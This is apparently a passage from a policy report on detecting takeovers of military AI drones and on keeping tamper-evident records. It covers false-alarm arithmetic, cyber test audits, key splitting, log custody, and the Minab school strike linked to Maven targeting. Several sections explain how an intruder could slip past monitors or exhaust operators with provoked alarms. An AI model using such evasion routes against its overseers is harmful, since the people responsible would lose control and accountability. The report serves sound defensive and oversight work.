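Adding a second sensor of the same quality helps a great deal if both must agree to raise an alarm and their errors are independent. Together they raise a false alarm on one clean flight in 10,000 and detect 98 of the 100 takeovers, so about half of the alarms are real. Independence is hard to achieve because runway heat, a hard landing or a surge in a shared power supply might disturb both sensors at once.

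| Rule, over a million flights | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 9,999 | 1 in 102 |
| Two must agree, independent errors | 98 | 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Two must agree, a tenth of each sensor's false alarms have a shared cause | 98 | 1,081 | 1 in 12 |
| Two must agree, half have a shared cause | 98 | 5,025 | 1 in 52 |

If just a tenth of the false alarms share a cause, requiring the sensors to agree loses most of its benefit. It also helps the attacker, who then has to defeat only one of the sensors. In some attacks this takes no effort. For example, a false label does not change how the drone flies, so a rule that requires the motion monitor to agree with the emission monitor would produce no alarm at 14:07.

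A false-alarm rate of 1% per flight is hard to achieve. To meet it on a ten-hour flight, a monitor that checks once a second must raise no more than about one false alarm per 3.6 million checks. The emission monitor that Zajic and colleagues built misjudged samples thousands of times as often. Waiting for several odd samples in a row before raising an alert narrows that gap, but by less if the errors come in clusters.

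A single sensor is still useful. Its alarm raises the chance of a takeover from one in 10,000 to about one in 100, which justifies a closer look. If a known enemy campaign is compromising one flight in 100, half of the same sensor's alarms are real. But in quieter times, a force that flies 100 missions a day would get about one false alarm a day and one real takeover every 100 days. Its staff would have investigated about a hundred false alarms by the time the real one came.

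### Weapon tests from 2012 to 2017

Tests of American weapons have shown how operators behave under such conditions. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed cybersecurity tests that the Pentagon had carried out between 2012 and 2017 on weapons under development. As GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reports, one test team worked inside a system for several weeks without anyone noticing. In another test, nobody discovered the team although it was deliberately "noisy" and made no attempt to hide. (A summary by Swire (2018), in *Summary*, merges these into a single case, but GAO describes them separately.)

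In other tests, there were signs of an attack, but operators missed or discounted them. Some intrusion detectors correctly flagged the testers' activity, but the users never learned of it. One detector worked and its warnings were visible, but operators had stopped paying attention because it was always "red". Several systems logged the testers' activity, but operators did not review the logs, and one system had no written procedure for reviewing them. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators did not suspect one because that system often crashed for no apparent reason.

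Noticing the attack was not always enough either. In one test, operators saw the intrusion attempts and tried to block them, but the testers easily got around the block. In another, the operators needed outside help to restore the system.

These cases show that each step can fail, but not how often. GAO withheld the names of the systems for security reasons and warned that the examples did not apply to all weapons. Some program officials thought the tests were unfair because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would have. Officials from the test organizations and the National Security Agency disagreed, pointing out that real adversaries do not have to finish in a few days or weeks. One team had only 41 hours with its system. The extra access would mainly have made it easier for the testers to get in, and it does much less to explain why operators ignored a working detector.

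### What later audits and tests found

That review's findings about weapons are now dated, and detection has improved since. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees realistic tests of weapons, also pays for red teams, groups of friendly hackers who attack military networks during exercises. *Cybersecurity*, in DOT&E's report for fiscal 2018, reviewed four years of exercises and found that defenders were getting better at detecting red teams but still needed to process reported incidents faster and more accurately. A common factor in successful defenses was a knowledgeable person with adequate tools.

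For fiscal 2023, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* reported that several major commands had become better at detecting and responding to threats quickly, and had stopped more attacks before the red teams reached their objectives. Red teams that got past the outer defenses generally succeeded.

Audits of the Pentagon's ordinary networks found a different weakness in how reports were handled after they were made. GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the department had reduced the number of incidents but had not fully implemented its processes for managing them. According to Nextgov's *DOD Must Enhance Cyber Incident Reporting and Sharing, Watchdog Says* (2022), the department's cybersecurity providers had no evidence that they had notified the appropriate leaders of an estimated 47% of the incidents they reported from 2015 to 2020. Some of those leaders may have heard by phone.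 Federal News Network reported that two providers, which together filed 69% of the reports in the central system, told the auditors that they made their entries only after resolving the incident. Entries made that late can be used for statistics, but they cannot warn anyone while the incident is still happening.

The latest results are similar. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers more than 70 assessments and notes that red teams are finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. It also describes gaps in reporting, coordination between organizations, and response after detection. For example, ship crews had trouble reporting and classifying cyber incidents.

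The same report contains the most encouraging evidence on how to fix this. Navy ships reported more incidents during red-team attacks when they worked with an embedded cyber defense team, which handed out preplanned responses before each assessment. DOT&E credits the team and the responses together, so the effect of the written responses alone is unknown. Still, a plan takes little effort to write. For the drone, it could be a one-line instruction beside the alarm to approve nothing from the AI until the live picture confirms it.

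An alert channel also has to be in the contract. A Pentagon guide quoted in GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) says, "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it". Three of the five programs GAO examined had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. The Army published guidance in 2022. The Navy, which is also responsible for the Marine Corps's guidance, told GAO in May 2026 that it expected to finish by the end of fiscal 2028.

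Someone then has to check that the alert works with real operators. The Pentagon requires cybersecurity testing during development for all its systems, including early prototypes, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*. But independent oversight of the later, more realistic tests has shrunk. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that staff cuts in 2025 had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its list, and that remaining staff had been assigned programs outside their expertise. According to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), which cites the GAO review, authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 while the list shrank from 265 programs to 173, which raised the load from about two programs per civilian post to almost six.

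### Choosing a response

An alarm can trigger anything from a message on a screen to a complete shutdown.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Effect if the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the operator | A little attention, and some trust in the next alarm | None until the operator acts |
| Reduce the AI's authority | Slower work, with more checks by people | The intruder can still watch and mislead, but has fewer ways to cause harm |
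| Return to base | The rest of the mission | The intruder loses the mission, but infected equipment comes home |
| Shut down | The mission and perhaps the aircraft | The intruder loses control, and evidence held in memory disappears |

A simple rule links these costs to the false-alarm arithmetic. If B is the harm that a response prevents when the alarm is real, and C is its cost when the alarm is false, the response is worthwhile on average when

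B / C > (1 − q) / q

With one sensor, q is about 1%, so the harm prevented has to be about 100 times the harm a false alarm causes. With two independent sensors, it has to be only slightly greater, and with two sensors that share a tenth of their false alarms, it has to be 11 times as great. Nobody can put an exact figure on the harm of a strike on a bus, but the rule explains why one sensor might reasonably trigger a notification or an extra check, while a return to base should usually require a second kind of evidence.

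A component other than the mission computer must carry out any response, because an intruder in the mission computer would ignore an order to reduce the AI's authority. For the drone, the ground station could reject an approval until the operator had confirmed the vehicle in a picture from another source. The flight controller could reject any waypoint without the operator's signature, or fly the drone home on a route stored before take-off. However, an enemy who can fake navigation signals may be able to lead the drone somewhere else on its way home.

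Shutting down an AI system is easier at a headquarters than on an aircraft in flight, which could crash. Headquarters staff can return to slower methods if they have kept in practice. If they have not, an enemy may be able to do as much damage by triggering the shutdown as by breaking into the system.

### Alarms that the enemy provokes

An enemy can trigger any automatic response, often with just a jammer, and can also provoke alarms to wear out the people who answer them. If jamming sets off a false alarm on an extra 10% of flights, the share of alarms that are real in the single-sensor example falls from one in 100 to about one in 1,100. A real break-in a few weeks later may then look like another false alarm.

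In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli considers the related question of when an autonomous weapon that has lost permission to do something should get it back. Suppose a loitering munition, which circles an area while it looks for a target, loses its data link and reliable navigation, and its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. The link then returns for a moment. If the software restores permission as soon as one reading looks good, an enemy who can jam in pulses has some control over when the weapon may attack.

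Oktenli's rule is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". Engineers call this hysteresis, and a household thermostat uses it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds. In the drone's motion monitor, for example, the running total might hover around its 10-metre threshold, with readings of 9, 11, 9, 11 and 9. With one threshold, the AI would lose and regain its authority twice within five seconds. If the monitor withdraws authority above 10 metres but restores it only after the total has stayed below 3 metres for ten minutes, the AI loses its authority once and does not regain it while the total hovers around 10.

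Slow recovery also has a drawback, because under a ten-minute rule an enemy could keep the AI's authority withdrawn indefinitely by jamming for five seconds every nine minutes, which is less than 1% of the time. Oktenli considers the similar objection that an enemy could jam continuously to create a sanctuary, and replies that leaving a weapon with full authority when its sensors are unreliable "simply converts uncertainty into permission". That is a good reason to withdraw permission to attack, but the enemy would still have a sanctuary.

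Keeping a minimum set of useful functions running throughout can shrink the sanctuary. In Oktenli's proposal, a weapon that may no longer attack could still navigate, follow a target, relay data or move to another area, losing only the permissions that depend on the evidence in doubt. The drone's response could depend on whether an outsider can cause the alarm. If its GPS and motion sensors disagree, it might stop relying on GPS but keep filming. An unfamiliar program on the mission computer is much harder to fake from the ground, so that alarm could justify ignoring the AI's proposals altogether.

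The conditions for restoring a system's authority should also differ between jamming and a suspected takeover. Ten minutes without anomalies is decent evidence that jamming has stopped but poor evidence that an intruder has left, because an intruder can stay quiet that long. A takeover alarm should therefore stay on until the security officer has grounds to reset it. The Modern War Institute has also published a warning against a single standard for all weapons. A short-range defense against a mass attack may need its authority back within moments, while a munition circling near civilians can wait.

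Oktenli would also tie each restored permission to the evidence behind it. If the sensor frame, the target track or the model version changed before the weapon acted, the permission would lapse. Red teams could test all this by plotting what a system is allowed to do, second by second, while they jam and deceive it. The plot would show whether authority drops when it should, whether pulsed jamming makes it switch back and forth, and whether a few seconds without interference are enough to restore it.

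## Who keeps the record, who may read it, and what the rules require

The security officer who resets an alarm and the staff who look after the recorder may work for the commander whose decisions an investigator will later examine. A separate recorder keeps out an intruder on the mission computer, but it does not stop an administrator who has the password and a reason to tamper with the record. Armed forces therefore also have to decide who runs the recorder, who holds its keys, and who can demand to see its contents.

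### Separating people as well as computers

Separation of duties is the rule that no one person should be able both to do something and to hide it. Companies apply it by not letting the clerk who approves payments also keep the books. On the drone, the mission computer's administrators would have no account on the recorder, and the recorder's administrators would have none on the mission computer. Anyone who wanted to misuse the aircraft and erase the traces would need an accomplice, and an intruder would have to steal two passwords instead of one.

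*CUSTOS: Toward Forensic-Ready Zero Trust* (2026), which describes a different system from the 2020 logger of the same name, applies the rule to stores of digital evidence. The software that collects evidence can add to the store but not change it. Investigators get a temporary account for a single authorized investigation and work on copies, while the store keeps a write-protected master. Destroying or releasing evidence requires two people's approval.

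Software agents need similar limits. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent often records its own approvals. In its example, a company's mail gateway logs an email as delivered, although the authorization server holds no permission for it. An auditor who read only the gateway's log would find nothing wrong. The paper therefore requires a record of actions that doesn't depend on the agent, permission granted in advance for the exact action, and a check for missing entries as well as altered ones. If evidence needed to settle a question is missing, the auditor has to call the question undecidable.

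The drone's ground station could tie an approval to the exact proposal by storing the approval with a hash of the label, the reason and the camera frame on the operator's screen.

### Splitting a key among three offices

The private key that opens the drone's camera frames and the first sealing key are too sensitive to leave with one office. A force can split either key using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It works because two points determine a straight line, while one does not.

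Suppose the key is the number 42, and the arithmetic wraps around at 101, much as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. A computer picks a random slope, here 30, and calculates

f(x) = 42 + 30x (mod 101)

The drone's unit receives f(1) = 72, the inspector general receives f(2) = 1, and an outside body receives f(3) = 31. If the inspector general and the outside body combine their shares, they get a slope of (31 − 1) / (3 − 2) = 30 and a key of 1 − 2 × 30 = −59, which wraps around to 42. The unit alone learns nothing about the key from its 72, because every possible key fits that share with some slope (42 with a slope of 30, 43 with a slope of 29, and so on). Real keys are about 77 digits long, but the method is the same. Thresholds of more than two shares use curves instead of lines.

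| Shares needed, out of three | Who can open the record alone | Who can keep it closed by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| One | Any office | Only all three together |
| Two | Nobody | Any two offices |
| Three | Nobody | Any one office |

Requiring two of the three shares is usually best, since a unit that loses its share, or claims to have lost it, cannot lock the others out. But the offices must not answer to the same person. If the unit and its headquarters each hold a share, one commander can order both to hand them over.

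The computer that creates the key has the whole key, as does any computer that reassembles it, so the offices have to trust those machines or watch each other use them. For signatures, they can avoid this problem with a threshold signature, in which each office signs with its own share and the parts combine into one valid signature without anyone assembling the key. The archive could then accept a correction, such as a note that the drone's clock was wrong, only if two offices had signed it. Splitting keys does not stop anyone from deleting the encrypted files, so more than one office needs a copy.

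### Committing to a log without showing it

An outside body can be useful even if it never reads the log. Suppose the force anchors the log every day by lodging its latest hash with a court or an inspector. In a dispute over the drone's 14:07 proposal, the force could show a judge that entry and its camera frame, prove that both belong to the anchored log, and keep the rest of the flight secret.

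The recipient should accept only one numbered hash per day, or the force could submit the hashes of two versions of the record and choose between them later. The hashes should arrive on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything flew, and each should cover all the force's systems. Otherwise the recipient, or a spy in its office, could count the missions.

A force can still claim to have lost the log, and no one can use the hash to make it produce the log. A law or contract has to set a consequence for failing to produce it, for instance by letting a court assume that the missing log would have harmed the force's case.

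### Four possible custodians

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an AI system's own log to a logbook that the crew writes. An airliner's flight recorder is more credible because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. Military AI has no settled arrangement like this, and each candidate for keeping the record has a drawback.

| Custodian | Case for | Case against |
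|---|---|---|
| The unit | Has the data at once, understands the mission, and needs no new clearances | May be the party under investigation; could lose the record along with the equipment |
| The vendor | Can read its own formats and spot a fault that several customers share | May have caused the fault; wants the next contract |
| An inspector general | Has clearances and legal powers, and stands outside the unit's chain of command | Belongs to the same department, whose head may be able to limit its work |
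| An outside body, such as a court or a parliamentary committee | Most credible to allies, victims and the public | Has fewer cleared staff and less technical knowledge; gives spies another place to look |

The deletion of UK Special Forces files shows the danger of letting a unit hold the only known copies of its records. An inspector general is a better choice to keep them, but the office's independence has limits. US law lets the defense secretary stop an inspector general's investigation that involves operational plans or intelligence, if the secretary judges this necessary for national security and explains the decision to Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general along with more than a dozen others.

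A separate office may also depend on the vendor without realizing it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading an audit's independence by who performs it, what AI platform they use and where their evidence comes from, and publishing all three grades with the result. In the paper's mathematical model, an internal audit that uses the provider's own logs and the same family of AI models as the system it examines finds nothing in the worst case. An inspector from a separate office who searched a vendor's logs with the vendor's AI would have the same problem.

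Armed forces have good reasons to keep these records secret. An enemy who obtained a year of the drone's logs could learn the range of its camera, which vehicles its AI misses, and what sets off its alarms. Targeting logs can also expose informants and intercepted communications. A large archive is more sensitive than any single entry, and a second copy adds another place to guard.

Commanders also worry that crews will speak less openly if every word may end up in court. To address this after aircraft accidents, US forces run a safety investigation separate from the legal one and promise its witnesses confidentiality. The promise protects what people tell safety investigators, but instrument data goes to both investigations, so the need for candour is not a reason to avoid preserving a log.

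These reasons justify restricting who reads a record, but they do much less to justify letting a unit hold the only copy. The force could keep the encrypted log, an inspector general could keep a second copy and one share of the key, and an outside body could hold another share and the daily hashes. The outside body would have no secrets to leak, and the unit could not open the log alone or alter it without being noticed.

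### Who needs to see what

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that accountability requires a forum that can question those responsible and demand a correction or some other consequence. A log provides evidence for such a forum, but keeping one does not by itself make anyone accountable. Different readers need different parts of the log.

After a strike based on the 14:07 proposal, engineers would need the camera frames, the scores and the software versions. The commander would need to know at once whether the other drones were safe to use. An investigator would need the approvals, the rules in force and the permissions. The family of someone on the bus might need only the time of the strike, the authority for it, the organization responsible and a way to seek redress. A full log would expose secrets to most of these readers, but a summary might leave out what someone needs to challenge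 the decision. Readers should therefore get different versions of the record, all with the same reference number so that a cleared investigator can check each one against the original.

### The tapes of the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members told investigators that the aircraft had been descending towards the ship and that its transponder had sent a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the radar and transponder data on tape. According to the official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the tapes showed an airliner on its assigned route, sending a civilian code and climbing from take-off until the missiles hit.

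Fogarty's report suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. It did not conclude that the crew had lied. The military code may have come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left the transponder reader set to the airport's position. Without the tapes, investigators would have had several honest witnesses who agreed on a mistaken account.

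Aegis both tracked the aircraft and recorded the data, so its tapes alone would have been poor evidence if anyone had suspected that an intruder had broken into the system. Nobody did, and information from USS Sides, a nearby frigate, supported the tapes. A second ship with its own radar provides a good independent check on such records.

Custody of the record was less independent. Fogarty served on the staff of Central Command, which directed US operations in the Gulf, and the Pentagon decided what to publish. It released an unclassified version of the report within seven weeks. But Admiral William Crowe, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the time, acknowledged only years later that the ship had been in Iranian waters when it fired, which contradicted earlier official statements.

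### Traceability in principles, directives and controls

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. The one on traceability calls for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". NATO's 2021 principles pair traceability with explainability and call for AI that people can understand and review. Both sets deal mainly with how people build, document and check a system, and neither specifies who should keep the log of an operation.

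The January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It also requires cybersecurity and anti-tamper measures suited to the consequences of losing control of a weapon, and an interface that gives operators clear feedback on the weapon's status. The directive does not require an independent recorder or alert, so that feedback could come from a compromised mission computer.

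The Pentagon's guide to managing cybersecurity risk in AI systems (DoD, 2025) is more relevant. It lists security controls from NIST's catalogue for each stage of a system's life. The lists for development and for use differ sharply on logs.

| NIST control | What it requires | In the guide's development list? | In its list for deployment and use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-5 | Divide duties among people and set their access to match | Yes | Yes |
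| AU-9 | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorized access, change and deletion | Yes | No |
| AU-9(3) | Protect the integrity of logs with cryptography | For AI models | No |
| AU-4(1) | Transfer logs to a different system or storage medium | For AI models | No |
| AU-9(2) | Store logs on a physically different system from the one they describe | No | No |
| AU-9(5) | Require two people to approve moving or deleting logs | No | No |

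The Pentagon requires that controls for all its systems be selected from a national-security baseline separate from the guide, so a weapon may still need a control that the guide omits. The guide only suggests priorities, and stakeholders decide which suggestions suit their system. Officials may also accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system at all if they document and justify the decision.

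Of these rules, AU-9(2) comes closest to requiring an independent recorder. NIST includes it in its baseline for high-impact systems, but whether a particular weapon must meet it depends on how officials classify and tailor that system. Even in a system that meets it, the monitored computer could write its own entries before sending them to a separate machine. In its explanation of AC-5, NIST recommends that people who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions, but this does not address where the entries come from. None of the principles, directives or controls requires every military AI system to have a recorder independent of the AI.

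Australia's defence policy requires an identifiable officer to be accountable for each function that uses AI, and forbids transferring that accountability to the technology, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires high-risk civilian systems to record events automatically, but it excludes systems that serve only military purposes. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) explains that companies must keep these logs for at least six months and give regulators access on request, but only if the companies control the logs. For nearly every category of high-risk system, the Act sets no minimum requirements for the logs' contents.

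A treaty could fill the gap for weapons, but not soon. On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention works by consensus, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. A group of government experts will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules.

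### Legal duties that depend on a record

States already have duties that are hard to fulfil without good records. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. Khachatryan argues in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability* that one review is not enough for software that keeps changing, and calls for repeated reviews signed by legal, technical and operational authorities, and for tamper-resistant records of every input and decision.

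A review before fielding is also the easiest time to find out whether a system can produce evidence. Lawyers could give the engineers a fictional strike and ask them to reconstruct it from the recorder alone. If the engineers cannot tell which camera frame led to which proposal, they can still change the design.

The Geneva Conventions also oblige states to search for people suspected of grave breaches and bring them to court. According to the Red Cross, customary law requires all states to investigate alleged war crimes by their own forces. Neither duty specifies a kind of log, but investigators judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time, so they need to know what that information was.

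*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a log can prove that nobody changed an entry and still fail to establish the fact on which a legal finding depends. Suppose one log shows that a database contained a warning about a target, and another shows that a commander approved the strike. Unless a third record connects them, nobody can tell whether the warning appeared on the commander's screen.

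### The school in Minab

That question matters in the best-known strike of the 2026 war in Iran. On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

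The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is strong. Two officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) said a US military inquiry reached that conclusion in its preliminary findings. In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind strikes on the school and a sports facility, and that both were war crimes, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission also accused Tehran of crimes against humanity, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

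Accounts of the mistake begin with old intelligence. The school was inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reported, citing Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but no one saw the note and the relevant systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

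The part that AI played is less clear.

- Senior US officials said that the Pentagon used Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, as Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. This describes the campaign in general, not the school.
- People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes, which summarizes the Bloomberg investigation, adds that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site beforehand.
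- The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attribute the mistake to people working with outdated information.
- Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).
- Anthropic's model Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest, The New York Times (2026) reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike, according to The Next Web.
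- David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, also believes that a human made the final decision. That was a personal assessment, not a finding.

These accounts are partly compatible, since Maven may have passed on an outdated label that people then failed to check. They differ on whether the recommendation made people less likely to check, and a log could help answer that. It would have to show the site's label, the date of the underlying intelligence, where Maven ranked the site, how long each approver looked at it, and what happened to the warnings. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed database warnings about severely outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency".

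Central Command controls much of the evidence in the investigation of its own strike. According to Cohen, it "locked down" the interviews with service members so that only a handful of officers could read them. A general from outside the command led the inquiry but submitted the report to Central Command in April, and the command still held it in July. The Defense Intelligence Agency had also not received an order for the full review of satellite images and other intelligence that normally follows a notable strike.

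A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the inquiry was meant to replace the agency's review because the case needed investigators who had no part in the strike, and that the delay came from failures that went back years and involved many layers. Using an outside general makes the inquiry more independent, but this does not help the public while the command that received the report withholds it.

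In March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon asking whether Maven had identified the school as a target. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By then more than 120 days had passed without a final public account, although an official told AP (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit. President Trump told Fox News that month, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report", and suggested without evidence that images of American missile fragments could be AI-generated. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed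 by AI* (2026).

None of these accounts suggests that an intruder altered Maven or its logs, and the public does not know how much the logs recorded. If the Pentagon needs to keep the logs secret for now, it could give their hashes to a court or a congressional committee so that any later change to the logs could be detected.

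## What separation costs, compared for three systems

Separating the recorder, the sensors and the alert channel from the monitored system requires extra money, weight and time, and a force cannot use the same arrangement everywhere. A small drone that its operators expect to lose, an air-defence battery and a headquarters tool for choosing targets face different adversaries and can spare different amounts of each.

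### A small expendable drone

The Pentagon's planned prices for one-way attack drones leave little room for the cost of a recorder. It intended to buy 30,000 drones at $5,000 each from February 2026 and later 150,000 at $2,300 each, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (2025). The prototype HardLog recorder cost $120, which is 2.4% of the higher price and 5.2% of the lower. Putting one in each of the 150,000 drones would cost $18 million, enough to buy about 7,800 more drones at the lower price.

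Extra weight shortens a rotor drone's flight more than extra electricity use does, because the power needed to hover is proportional to the drone's mass raised to the exponent 1.5. Suppose a 2-kilogram drone hovers on 300 watts and flies for 30 minutes. Adding a 100-gram recorder raises the hovering power to about 323 watts, and the recorder draws another 5 watts, so the flight time falls to about 27.5 minutes. A memory card weighs under a gram and makes almost no difference.

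For first-person-view (FPV) strike drones, which a pilot steers by watching the camera's video, the most likely adversary is an enemy who picks up the wreck. *Engines of war* cites an estimate by the British defence institute RUSI that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's FPV strike drones fail to reach their targets. The ones that succeed blow up, along with anything they carry. The force therefore seldom gets an on-board recorder back, and the main recorder belongs on the ground, connected directly to the radio receiver.

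The drone then needs only a memory card and a small chip on the camera cable. The chip hashes each frame before the mission computer can alter it, encrypts the video for storage, and sends authenticated hashes to the ground by radio. The camera cable and the ground receiver are the capture points, and a gap in the stream of hashes is the only alert. This design has no tamper sensors, emission monitor or operating-system log, so an investigator could check what the camera recorded but might never learn how an intruder got in.

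A force could also put full recorders in one drone in 20, which would cut the cost from $18 million to $0.9 million. A fault in the software that all the drones share would probably show up in the sample, especially on training flights, since those drones come back. But the sample would rarely include the particular strike an investigator asks about, and investigators may ask about many strikes. The Institute for the Study of War puts 2025 production at around two million FPV drones in Russia and close to three million in Ukraine. A UN inquiry concluded that Russia's use of them against civilians amounted to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

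A recorder's price matters less for larger drones. Ukrainian long-range attack drones cost $20,000 to $80,000, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. A $120 recorder would add at most 0.6%. But only about 10 drones in a salvo of 100 to 150 typically reach a well-defended target, so the drones' records also have to leave the aircraft during the flight.

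### One hour of video over a narrow link

A drone under jamming may have only a slow backup radio. At 9.6 kilobits per second, sending an hour of ordinary video would take about three weeks, while hashes of the same video just fit:

- Video: 5,000,000 bits per second ÷ 8 × 3,600 seconds = 2.25 GB an hour
- Hashes: 32 bytes × 30 frames per second × 3,600 seconds = 3.46 MB an hour, or 7,680 bits per second

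The hashes take up 80% of the link before overheads. Message numbers and authentication tags need some of the rest, and an error-correcting code that adds one bit for every three would bring the total to at least 10,240 bits per second, more than the link can carry. Sending one Merkle root for each batch of frames takes far less capacity.

| What the drone sends | Data per hour | Share of the link | Time on the air per hour |
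|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 2.25 GB | 521 times its capacity | Impossible |
| A hash of every frame | 3.46 MB | 80% | 48 minutes |
| One root a second | 115 KB | 2.7% | 96 seconds |
| One root a minute | 1.9 KB | 0.04% | 1.6 seconds |

If the drone crashes and someone recovers the memory card, the hashes can confirm that nobody has altered the video since the chip processed it. If the card burns, the hashes show that the camera was producing frames at 14:07, but not whether it was filming a bus or a truck.

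A full list of hashes works better than a root if the card is damaged. An investigator with the list can check any frame that survives intact, whereas checking one against a root for 30 frames also requires up to five other hashes from the drone, and those may have burned too. The hashes must cover the exact compressed data on the card, because a copy recompressed for television will not match. Most compressed frames store only the changes from earlier ones, so an investigator may be able to authenticate a frame but not display it.

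Sending one root a second leaves enough of the link free for an occasional picture. A 20-kilobyte still takes about 17 seconds to send. In the 14:07 example, the operator approved the false proposal 20 seconds after it arrived, so a still copied straight from the camera cable could have shown the bus three seconds before the approval. Overheads would probably delay the still until after the approval, so the ground station should hold each approval until the picture is on the screen. If the memory card burned, that still would also be the only image left.

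Expensive aircraft carry memory that survives a crash. After an F-35 accident, the U.S. Marine Corps (2024) could establish that the pilot raised the landing gear at 13:32:26, twenty seconds after an electrical fault disrupted displays, navigation and communications. NASA (2003) used both transmitted data and data from the on-board recorder to reconstruct the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

Radio transmissions can also reveal positions. Russia's Rubicon units hunt Ukrainian drone operators, according to Forces News' *Ukraine can't concentrate forces due to Russia's developed precision warfare strategy*. A stream of hashes exposes the drone but not its operator, as long as the ground recorder never transmits, even to acknowledge a message. Sending one root a minute instead of every hash cuts transmission time from 48 minutes an hour to under two seconds, but can widen the tamper window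 to a minute.

### The recorders that Patriot batteries left unused

Operators may also refuse a recorder because they fear it will break the system it records. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system had no built-in recorder. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) reports that US commanders decided against using the available portable recorders because they believed these could cause an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders used recorders on the batteries they controlled and passed the data to the US Army.

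Even so, digital recorders ran in only three of roughly 47 engagements, according to *Video evidence on the effectiveness of patriot during the 1991 gulf war* (1993). These may be the engagements for which the Army had mission tapes from Tel Aviv, dated 9, 11 and 19 February.

The Israeli data exposed a serious fault. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count with a 24-bit number, which was too short to be exact. The longer the computer ran, the larger the error became. To follow an Iraqi Scud missile, the computer predicted where the missile would be next and looked only there, so the search area shifted by roughly

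shift = missile speed × timing error

GAO published the figures, which imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second.

| Hours of continuous running | Timing error | Shift of the search area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

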